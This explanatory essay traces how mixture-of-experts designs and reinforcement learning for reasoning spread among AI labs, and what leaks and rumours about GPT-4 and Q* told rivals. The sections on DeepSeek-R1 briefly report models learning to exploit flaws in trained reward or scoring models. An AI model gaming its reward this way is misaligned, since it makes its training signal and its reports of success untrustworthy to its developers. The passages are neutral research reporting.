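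China's M6 and FastMoE came out two months after Switch Transformer, and Wu Dao 2.0 came out five months after it. But at least part of this work began before the Switch Transformer paper was published. One member of the Wu Dao project told Zeta Alpha that he had joined it in late 2020, before the paper came out. GShard is probably the better starting point, which makes the lags about nine and eleven months. Even then, Chinese labs needed no more than a year to read the papers, write new training software for different chips and train a model of the same nominal size.

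Microsoft and Meta also built MoE systems in this period. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) describes a 10-billion-parameter Microsoft translation model for 50 languages and reports a fivefold reduction in training time. Meta trained models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and released the models and code. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021), Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues found that the largest model consistently beat a dense 6.7-billion-parameter model that used the same compute.

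### Why dense models stayed in use

After Wu Dao 2.0, the Tsinghua group returned to a dense design for its next model, GLM-130B. The group explained in 2022 that MoE models did not perform as well as dense models of the same scale. That is a demanding comparison, since a dense model with 1.75 trillion parameters would have needed vastly more compute. But the explanation is consistent with what Jie Tang, who led the Wu Dao project, told Zeta Alpha a month after the launch, that adding parameters through MoE did not guarantee better performance. FastMoE also did not yet support a load-balancing loss at that time. In January 2022, seven months after the Wu Dao 2.0 announcement, Microsoft's researchers noted that no results from full-scale training with FastMoE were available.

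Google's own researchers had trouble keeping training stable, because a small change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert. When Fedus and colleagues trained in a fast, low-precision number format, the model broke down. They fixed this by running only the router in higher precision, and made training more stable by starting from smaller random weights. These measures were enough for their 1.6-trillion-parameter model, but not always for Switch-XXL, which had 395 billion parameters and used about seven times as much compute per sequence of text. Switch-XXL learned more from each training step than any of their other models, but because it was unstable, they did not train it for as long as T5.

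Communication between chips also slowed MoE models down. The experts sit on different chips, so each MoE layer has to send tokens across the network and collect the results. Shazeer and colleagues had warned in 2017 that a cluster of GPUs can calculate thousands of times faster than it can move data between them. FastMoE's developers measured the effect on a small cluster with one GPU in each of eight machines. Performance halved when they went from one GPU to two, and going from two to eight raised it only 2.5 times.

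Mixture-of-experts models also needed a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, Wu Dao 2.0 needed 3,500 gigabytes, or 44 chips with 80 gigabytes each, to do about as much calculation per token as a model that fits on one chip. A university could hardly offer that to the public. The Tsinghua group chose the size of GLM-130B so that anyone with a single eight-chip server could run it. Fedus and colleagues tried to avoid the memory problem by training a small dense model on the outputs of a large MoE, but this preserved only about 30 per cent of the gain in quality.

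MoE models also gave disappointing results when developers fine-tuned them for particular tasks, which was how most people used language models in 2021. Switch-XXL predicted text better than T5-XXL but scored 87.5 on the language test SuperGLUE, against 89.3 for T5-XXL. Part of the gap may be because Switch-XXL was trained on only about half as much text. But Artetxe and colleagues also found that MoE models had an advantage except in fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a model with so many parameters easily memorises a small set of examples. Fedus and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly switching off a large share of the values inside the experts during fine-tuning.

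A lab had to weigh these drawbacks against a gain that shrank as its compute budget grew. In Meta's experiments, an MoE matched a dense model using about a quarter of the compute at modest budgets, but the advantage narrowed at larger scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, estimates that MoE multiplies effective compute by about 2, or perhaps 3 with DeepSeek's later refinements. It was written quickly by a self-described non-expert, and its estimate rests largely on one other study. If the estimate is roughly right, a rich lab in 2021 could get a similar result by doubling its compute and avoid a year of difficult engineering. Fedus and colleagues also thought that dense models had been so successful, partly because chips and software had developed around them, that few people looked for alternatives.

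### Mixtral and DeepSeek

Mixtral, which Mistral released with open weights, made the design popular outside the largest companies. It matched or beat Llama 2 70B, Meta's best open-weight model at the time, on most standard tests while using less than a fifth as many parameters per token. Its routing was close to GShard's. In March 2024, the American company Databricks released DBRX, which had 16 experts per layer and used four for each token.

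DeepSeek changed the design of the experts. *DeepSeekMoE* came out in January 2024, a month after Mixtral, but it covers models of several sizes, so the work must have begun well before Mixtral's release. The paper addresses two weaknesses of having a few large experts. Each expert has to handle many unrelated kinds of token, and several experts learn the same common knowledge, such as basic grammar.

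DeepSeek addressed the first weakness by cutting the experts into smaller ones and using more of them at a time. If a layer has 16 experts and uses two for each token, the router can choose among 120 pairs. Cutting each expert into four gives the layer 64 small experts, and it can use eight of them for the same compute, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. To stop the experts from all learning the same things, DeepSeek also made some of them shared, meaning that every token passes through them regardless of the router's choices. Microsoft researchers had already used an early form of the shared expert in DeepSpeed-MoE.

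DeepSeek's 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's own dense 7B model while using about 40 per cent of the computation. In a smaller test with 2 billion parameters, the design nearly matched a dense model with the same total number of parameters, which the team regarded as the upper limit for an MoE. The Tsinghua group had found that its own MoE fell short of this standard. DeepSeek also fine-tuned the 16-billion-parameter model into a working chat assistant, so the old weakness in fine-tuning no longer prevented ordinary use.

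DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion per token. Each of its MoE layers had one shared expert and 256 others, and the router chose eight of the others for each token. DeepSeek largely gave up the load-balancing loss, which can push the router towards a worse expert to even out the load. Instead, the training program adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score when the router chooses. After each step, it lowers the bonus slightly if the expert was overloaded and raises it if the expert was underloaded. The bonus affects only which experts run, and the weights in the final sum still come from the original scores. DeepSeek kept a very small balancing loss within each text as a safeguard. Yang and colleagues at Alibaba had noticed in 2021 that enforced balance could reduce quality, but they had argued for tolerating the imbalance, which becomes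 inefficient when a model runs on thousands of chips.

To limit communication, DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to experts on at most four machines, and DeepSeek wrote its software so that data travels while the chips do other calculations. The company reported that instability never forced it to restart the training run from an earlier point. The model still needs a lot of memory, but this matters less to a company with many users, because enough simultaneous use gives every expert work to do. DeepSeek described serving the model from groups of 320 GPUs, most of which held a single expert per layer.

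### The standard design of 2025 and 2026

Meta trained its first trillion-parameter MoE in 2021 but chose a dense design for Llama 3 in 2024 to keep training stable. It switched to MoE with Llama 4 in April 2025. OpenAI reportedly used MoE in GPT-4, and in August 2025 it released its gpt-oss models, whose public weights show that they are MoEs. Mistral alternated between the two designs. Its Large 2 of 2024 was dense, but Large 3 and Large 4 are MoEs.

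| Released | Model | Developer | Total parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI, France | 46.7 | 12.9 | 28% |
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE 16B | DeepSeek, China | 16.4 | 2.8 | 17% |
| March 2024 | DBRX | Databricks, United States | 132 | 36 | 27% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 671 | 37 | 6% |
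| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, United States | 400 | 17 | 4% |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China | 1,000 | 32 | 3% |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, United States | 117 | 5.1 | 4% |
| 2026 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Alibaba, China | 2,400 | 95 | 4% |

The share of parameters that each token uses fell from more than a quarter in Mixtral to between 3 and 6 per cent in the large models from DeepSeek-V3 onwards. Total size kept growing, and by October 2026 four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, had more than two trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. ChinaTalk links the design to China's shortage of compute, since an MoE gets more out of each FLOP. The shortage may well have made Chinese labs keener to use the design, but it cannot be the whole reason, because Meta and OpenAI use it too.

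Some of the people behind the early Chinese versions of MoE took the method up again once it worked better. Zhilin Yang, who helped develop FastMoE, later co-founded Moonshot AI. Jie Tang's group at Tsinghua had close ties to Zhipu AI, which returned to MoE with GLM-4.5 in July 2025, four years after Wu Dao 2.0.

### What delayed the idea

Llama 4 came eight years after the paper by Shazeer and colleagues, and secrecy explains little of that delay. Google knew every detail of its own method and had trained a second MoE with over a trillion parameters, GLaM. It still chose a dense design for PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, more than a year after Switch Transformer. Meta and the Tsinghua group also had their own working MoE software and experience when they chose dense designs.

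Google kept its training system private, so Alibaba and the FastMoE team each had to write software that Google already had. That work took months, but it was several more years before most labs preferred mixture-of-experts.

Secrecy may have mattered more for the later improvements. Meta and Moonshot AI released their large MoE models within seven months of DeepSeek-V3, and both Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 have a shared expert. If DeepSeek had kept its fixes secret, other labs might have needed longer to find their own. It is hard to tell how much longer, because labs also had a growing incentive to use MoE. Companies were by then serving chatbots to many millions of people, so a lower cost per token was worth far more than in 2021. Closed labs may also have solved the same problems earlier in secret. If the reports about GPT-4 are right, OpenAI had a large MoE working by 2022, and the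 release dates of open models make the design's adoption look later than it was.

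## How did reinforcement learning for reasoning spread after o1?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread within months, although OpenAI, which first showed it working at scale, kept its method secret. By comparison, most labs took years to prefer mixture-of-experts after Google had published it. OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) before it answers, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released a similar model 69 days later, and by the end of February 2025 Alibaba, Google, Moonshot AI and Anthropic had reasoning models too.

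### How the training works

The lab starts with a pre-trained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition maths or coding exercises with tests. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
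3. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Nobody has to write out solutions for the model to imitate. If attempts that double-check a calculation are right more often, the training makes double-checking more common.

DeepSeek's way of doing the third step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, defined the advantage of attempt i as:

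Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, mean(r) is the group's average reward, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. A right attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts in the group are right. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If three are right, each right attempt has 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73.

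If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, the standard deviation is zero. The formula in *AgentMath* (2025) includes a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) kept only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

The method therefore works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. If it solves a problem 15 per cent of the time, 16 attempts have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one right answer. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, that chance is under 2 per cent, so nearly all the compute is wasted.

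In the fourth step, the program adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

ρᵢ is the probability of the attempt under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, so it starts at 1. For a good attempt, the first term grows with ρᵢ until ρᵢ reaches 1 + ε. The clip function cancels any gain beyond that, so a single batch of attempts can't change the model too much. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

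GRPO does without the second network that the usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs. That network is typically about as large as the model and must predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepSeek-R1* that this prediction is especially hard with long reasoning, because the model may later contradict what it has already written. But GRPO was not essential. When they compared the two methods on maths problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at the usual setting but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO uses less memory and compute, which matters most to labs that have little of them.

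### Training compute and test-time compute

A lab uses training compute before it releases a model and test-time compute whenever the model answers a question. A longer chain of thought takes more test-time compute because the network runs again for every token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which takes about 74 billion FLOP, so an answer of 30,000 tokens takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting the extra attention computation that long texts require. DeepSeek would have to serve almost two billion such answers to match the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training.

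More test-time compute can make the same model much more accurate. DeepSeek reported that its first reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview, solved 21 per cent of problems from AIME, an American maths competition for strong high-school students, when it used fewer than 1,000 tokens. It solved 66.7 per cent when it used more than 100,000, according to *DeepSeek Takes On OpenAI, Robots Fold Laundry, Amazon and Anthropic Expand Partnership*, an issue of an AI newsletter. A lab can also let the model answer the same question many times. OpenAI's o1 solved 74 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt each, 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a scoring program chose among 1,000.

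### What was public before o1

Researchers had published most of the techniques behind reinforcement learning for reasoning by the summer of 2024. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning for a set of questions, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. When the model answered wrongly, they gave it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it.

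OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step* in May 2023. Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 human ratings to train a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. This model was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained only on whether the final answer was right.

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. Shao and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions, with 64 attempts at each. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose modestly, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. Each attempt was limited to 1,024 tokens, which left the model little room to check its work or start again. A trained reward model scored the attempts, whereas DeepSeek later used simple rules to score R1's.

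Shao and colleagues also found that the training made the model more consistent but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. When the model attempted a problem several times, its most common answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not improve. These results gave little reason to expect that the same algorithm would soon produce a model comparable to o1.

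In August 2024, Snell and colleagues from the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind found that extra compute at test time could let a small model beat one 14 times as large, provided the small model already had some success on the questions.

### What OpenAI disclosed

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach o1 to think productively with its chain of thought, and that the training used data very efficiently. It reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The model had learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first was not working. OpenAI also published several chains of thought from the preview version.

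The scores showed how much reinforcement learning could improve reasoning. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved only 12 per cent of the AIME problems, while o1 solved 74 per cent. On difficult science questions, o1 did better than experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison.

OpenAI did not name the algorithm or describe the training problems, rewards, model size or amount of compute. The charts had a compute axis, but rivals could not tell from it how much training they would need. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage among other reasons. Rivals therefore knew that the approach could work and roughly what to try, and they had a few samples of the reasoning to aim for. Several training methods were still plausible, and *o1 a technical primer* discussed four hypotheses about how o1 worked.

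### The followers

| Date | Days after o1 | Model | Developer | What the developer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek, China | Access through a chatbot |
| 27 November 2024 | 76 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba, China | Weights |
| 19 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google, United States | Access only |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | Weights and a paper on the method |
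| 20 January 2025 | 130 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI, China | A paper on the method |
| 24 February 2025 | 165 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, United States | Access only |
| 5 March 2025 | 174 | QwQ-32B | Alibaba, China | Weights |

DeepSeek (2024) said R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview, the early version of o1 that customers could use, on two maths tests. *Reasoning Revealed* gives the company's figures as 52.5 per cent for R1-Lite-Preview and 44.6 for o1-preview on AIME, and 91.6 and 85.5 on MATH. DeepSeek's model was weaker on science, coding and logic. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* (2024) noted that DeepSeek did not explain how it had trained the model, so the 69 days between the two releases show only how long a rival product took to appear. Other labs had to wait another two months to learn DeepSeek's training method.

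Alibaba followed a week after DeepSeek with QwQ, which the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) called "clearly inspired by" o1.

Anthropic may have built a reasoning model months before it released one. A footnote in an Epoch AI essay repeats a claim that the company reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The claim is hearsay from an unnamed source, although the essay treats it as believable. If it is true, Anthropic waited about five more months before selling a reasoning model.

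### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek used GRPO to train two reasoning models from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained version of its large mixture-of-experts model. For R1-Zero, the simpler of the two, DeepSeek skipped the usual first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers. The team suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

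The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and the right format. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran code against test cases. Guo and colleagues avoided trained reward models for reasoning problems because they had found that, in long training runs, a model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem, each up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to 65,536. It made 512 attempts in each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total.

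During training, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The answers also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common when the model went back over its own work.

R1-Zero was not a pleasant product. It mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore put the same base model through four stages:

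1. DeepSeek trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most came from R1-Zero, and people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten them.
2. It applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It trained the model on a larger set of examples, about 600,000 correct solutions written by unfinished versions of R1 and 200,000 other texts, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.
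4. It applied reinforcement learning again and, in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, used trained reward models to make the answers more helpful and harmless.

This extra work hardly improved the model's mathematics. The first stage lowered the AIME score from R1-Zero's 77.9 per cent to 59.0, and the later stages raised it to 79.8. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5, below R1-Zero's 75.8. But on one test of following instructions, R1 scored 83.3, compared with 46.6 for R1-Zero. A rival that wanted only the reasoning ability could have stopped after reinforcement learning, which was also the simplest part of the training process to describe.

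In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, including AIME. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that this version gave the cost of training R1 for the first time, $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek also added information on safety and on the kinds of training data. The revised paper lists 26,000 problems in maths, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. OpenAI researchers had reportedly claimed that R1 learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied to the referees.

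The reasoning stage thus cost about 5 per cent as much as the base model, probably not counting earlier experiments. This helps explain why other labs followed so quickly. A lab that already had a strong base model could try the new method on it within weeks, without a new pre-training run, which is the slow and expensive part of building a model. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, ten times its estimate for R1. The guess, which Epoch calls speculative, assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

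### How much did the announcement give away?

Moonshot AI published its own method in the same week as DeepSeek. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) also had the model make several attempts, rewarded the correct ones and compared each reward with the group's average. In the earlier example with one right answer out of four, the right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, the same as GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. They did not use a second network to predict rewards, a judge for the individual steps, or tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations of a solution. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5 per cent on AIME.

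Two Chinese labs reached almost the same simple recipe within 130 days of OpenAI's announcement of o1, which did not include the recipe. This was possible partly because OpenAI had accurately said, in one sentence, that o1 learned through reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. Both labs found that little else was necessary. Du and colleagues cite OpenAI for the idea.

But the sentence was not enough by itself, because it was compatible with tree search, which *what is o1; why is it a big deal?* (2024) called likely five days after the announcement. DeepSeek tried tree search and models that judged each reasoning step, and reported in January 2025 that neither had worked well for it at scale. A lab needed a strong base model, a working system for reinforcement learning and enough compute to find out which approaches to discard. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said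 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

The charts may have been the most useful part of the o1 announcement. A lab that had tried reinforcement learning in early 2024 and gained five percentage points had no strong reason to spend far more on it. The charts, published in September, showed that accuracy kept rising with more training and longer answers. DeepSeek's changes between DeepSeekMath and R1 fit this explanation. It kept the algorithm but allowed attempts at least 32 times as long and used a far larger base model. The papers do not show how much of this DeepSeek had planned before it saw o1.

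### Replications of R1

R1 spread the method further because DeepSeek published the training recipe as well as the weights, though not the training data or code. Within days, the open-source company Hugging Face started Open-R1, a project to fill these gaps. By 4 February, 15 days after R1's release, it had released its own training script for GRPO, and others had already used it to improve a range of models. In *Reliable 'reasoning' AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025), Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face said that people had trained reasoning into models small enough to run in a web browser.

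Small groups soon had measurable results. *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* lists an AIME score of 26.7 per cent for SimpleRL, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. That was twice the score of Alibaba's standard assistant of the same size. DeepScaleR itself scored 43.1 per cent with only 1.5 billion parameters, about level with o1-preview, whose score its developers gave as 40.0 and OpenAI had reported as 44.6. The comparison covers only mathematics, and DeepScaleR was built from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers, not from an ordinary base model. That starting model already scored 28.8 per cent.

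Alibaba's QwQ-32B came out 44 days after R1. Willison (2025) reported the company's claim that reinforcement learning had made the model perform as well as R1, which has 21 times as many parameters. The two models differ much less in compute per token, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model.

American labs also took up GRPO. The 2025 survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* describes SWE-RL, a Meta project that used GRPO to train a model to repair software. The reward depended on how closely the model's correction matched the one human programmers had made. The model solved 41 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best result so far for a medium-sized model.

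Yu and colleagues, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, could not at first match DeepSeek's results with the published recipe. In March 2025, they reported in *DAPO* that their first run with plain GRPO reached 30 per cent on AIME, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent for reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details, and they reached 50 per cent after making several changes. These included discarding groups of answers that were all right or all wrong, and raising the upper limit in the clip function so that the probability of unlikely words could rise faster.

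DeepSeek's revised paper later confirmed that this limit matters. Guo and colleagues had set the limit, ε, to 10 rather than the common 0.2, and they warned that a low value hurts performance and a high one can make training unstable. This is a practical detail, and ByteDance's team had to find its own solution by experiment. Researchers were still refining the formula in July 2026, when *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) came out.

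### OpenAI's head start

The days in the table count from OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI had the method working before that. A version of o1 with extra training in programming took part in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics in early September, so o1 itself must have existed by the summer. The research behind it is older. *Let's Verify Step by Step* came out 16 months before the announcement, and its first author, Hunter Lightman, was on the o1 team, as Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* shows.

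Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the method first worked. If the November 2023 press reports about a project called Q* referred to an early version, the gap between OpenAI's internal discovery and DeepSeek's R1 was about 14 months, not four. OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1.

DeepSeek had also begun working on reasoning before o1 came out. At least seven of R1's 18 core contributors had co-written the DeepSeekMath paper, including Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, and Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, who created R1-Zero. They had been training models to reason with reinforcement learning since at least February 2024, so DeepSeek took much longer to build R1 than the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

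## What do rumours and leaks tell a rival?

Rumours about OpenAI's work on reasoning had been going round for almost ten months when the company announced o1. No rival released a comparable model in that time, but DeepSeek released one 69 days after OpenAI published its results. A rival usually learns from a rumour that another lab considers an approach worth spending money on. The rival still has to work out the method, and sometimes the rumour is about the wrong approach. An accidental leak can reveal much more, as when Anthropic published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in March 2026.

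### The size and design of GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its researchers described their methods only in general terms. They kept the model's size, the exact training data and the number of chips secret, according to Fortune (2023). Speculation had begun by January, when Dylan Patel, chief analyst at the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in *The AI Brick Wall* (2023) that dense models were close to a practical limit and predicted which techniques would take GPT-4 past it. After the launch, the news outlet Semafor put the model's size at one trillion parameters, citing eight anonymous sources, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

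In June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, made a more detailed claim on *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. He said that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part. He said OpenAI could not make a single model any bigger and was gaining little from longer training, so it trained the same model eight times and combined the results with "some little trick". He did not explain how he knew, and claimed only to have some rough numbers. The hosts, Shawn Wang and Alessio Fanelli, warned in their episode notes that the discussion of GPT-4 was mostly rumour. But Soumith Chintala, one of the founders of the PyTorch software library, wrote that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around without wanting to say it aloud.

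On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) gave a fuller account in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They said it came from many sources and put the details behind a paywall, but the details soon appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised both versions.

| | Hotz, June 2023 | SemiAnalysis, July 2023 |
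|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 × 220 billion = 1.76 trillion | About 1.8 trillion |
| Experts | 8 | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each |
| How the model uses them | "16 inferences", not explained | Two experts at a time |
| Training data | Not given | About 13 trillion tokens |
| Training cost | Not given | About $63 million |

Hotz's eight models of 220 billion parameters total 1.76 trillion, and SemiAnalysis's 16 experts of 111 billion total 1.78 trillion. The totals are close, but the designs differ. Hotz may have heard the right numbers and misunderstood them, since two experts of 111 billion parameters make 222 billion, and 16 experts make eight such pairs. That is only a guess, but the difference would have mattered to a rival. A lab that took Hotz literally would have trained eight complete models and then looked for a way to combine them. The SemiAnalysis version is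 close to GShard, Google's 2020 design, which sent each token to at most two experts.

Of the leaked details about GPT-4, its total size has the best support. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024). Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used, so Huang was in a good position to know, although he may have been repeating the published figure. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used the same figure but noted that leading labs do not release such details. OpenAI made no statement when Hotz's claim came out. The claims about the number of experts, the amount of training data and the cost still come mainly from SemiAnalysis and its unnamed sources.

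People soon treated the rumour as fact. When Jordan Schneider interviewed the Latent Space hosts in early 2024, Wang said outsiders still did not know GPT-4's size. But Schneider and Hauser report that Fanelli used Hotz's figure of 220 billion parameters to calculate that running GPT-4 would take 3.5 terabytes of memory, or 43 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

A competent rival could have learned from these reports why OpenAI chose a mixture-of-experts. Patel and Wong explained that it makes a very large model affordable to serve. To produce each token, the chips must read every parameter the model uses from memory. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the chips would read 2 terabytes per token. Patel and Wong thought about 33 tokens a second would satisfy even fast readers. That speed would require reading about 67 terabytes a second,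 which is more than eight H100s can do. Yet OpenAI was serving a larger model at reading speed on older chips, for 6 cents per 1,000 tokens.

A rival would still have had to keep the training stable and spread the work evenly among the experts, problems that had troubled Google and Alibaba. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI was hiding the design because others could replicate it, and they expected eight or more companies to match GPT-4 soon. Patel told Semafor that failed attempts are among the largest costs in AI, and that followers could avoid many such failures because OpenAI's and Google's were partly public. He may have underestimated the remaining work, since Wang said in early 2024 that no open-source model came close to the original GPT-4.

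The information also went out of date. In December 2024, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion parameters, though he warned he could be off by a factor of two. A rival that set out in 2023 to build a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would have been copying a size that OpenAI was about to abandon.

### Q* and Strawberry

On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The story (Tong, Dastin and Hu, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, 2023) relied on two people familiar with the matter, who described the letter from the researchers as a key development before the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The project, called Q*, could reportedly solve maths problems at the level of a primary-school pupil.

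A later account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, says instead that the directors dismissed Altman because they had come to distrust him. It summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The two sources may have been right that OpenAI had made progress in reasoning but wrong about how much this mattered to the board.

Reuters had revealed little more than the name Q* and some general results, so outsiders tried to work out the method from the name and from published papers. Some thought Q* combined Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each possible action, with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. Two days after the report, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, published a more detailed guess. *The Q\* hypothesis* (Lambert, 2023) proposed a combination of tree-of-thoughts reasoning and process reward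 models. In tree-of-thoughts reasoning, a model writes several possible next steps, rates them and continues from the most promising. A process reward model, like the one in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scores each step of a solution. The guess was sensible because OpenAI had published that paper only six months earlier.

In July 2024, Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry. One source compared it to STaR, the 2022 method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning. That was closer to the reinforcement learning OpenAI described when it announced o1 in September, but many people still expected some form of search. From the New World's *OpenAI's o1 “Strawberry”* (2024) quoted OpenAI's sentence about reinforcement learning but still described o1 as probably blurring the line between chain of thought and tree search.

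By December 2024, Lambert had changed his mind. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), he argued that o1 simply wrote one long chain of thought, and that OpenAI's presentation had made people think of search. It is unclear whether OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, since its announcement had correctly named reinforcement learning and the chain of thought.

DeepSeek tried both of the popular guesses and explained in the January 2025 version of the R1 paper why neither had worked. Guo and colleagues had three problems with process reward models:

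- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the scoring model's flaws, and retraining the scoring model takes more compute.

A process reward model could still help pick the best of several finished answers, but the benefit was too small to justify the extra compute.

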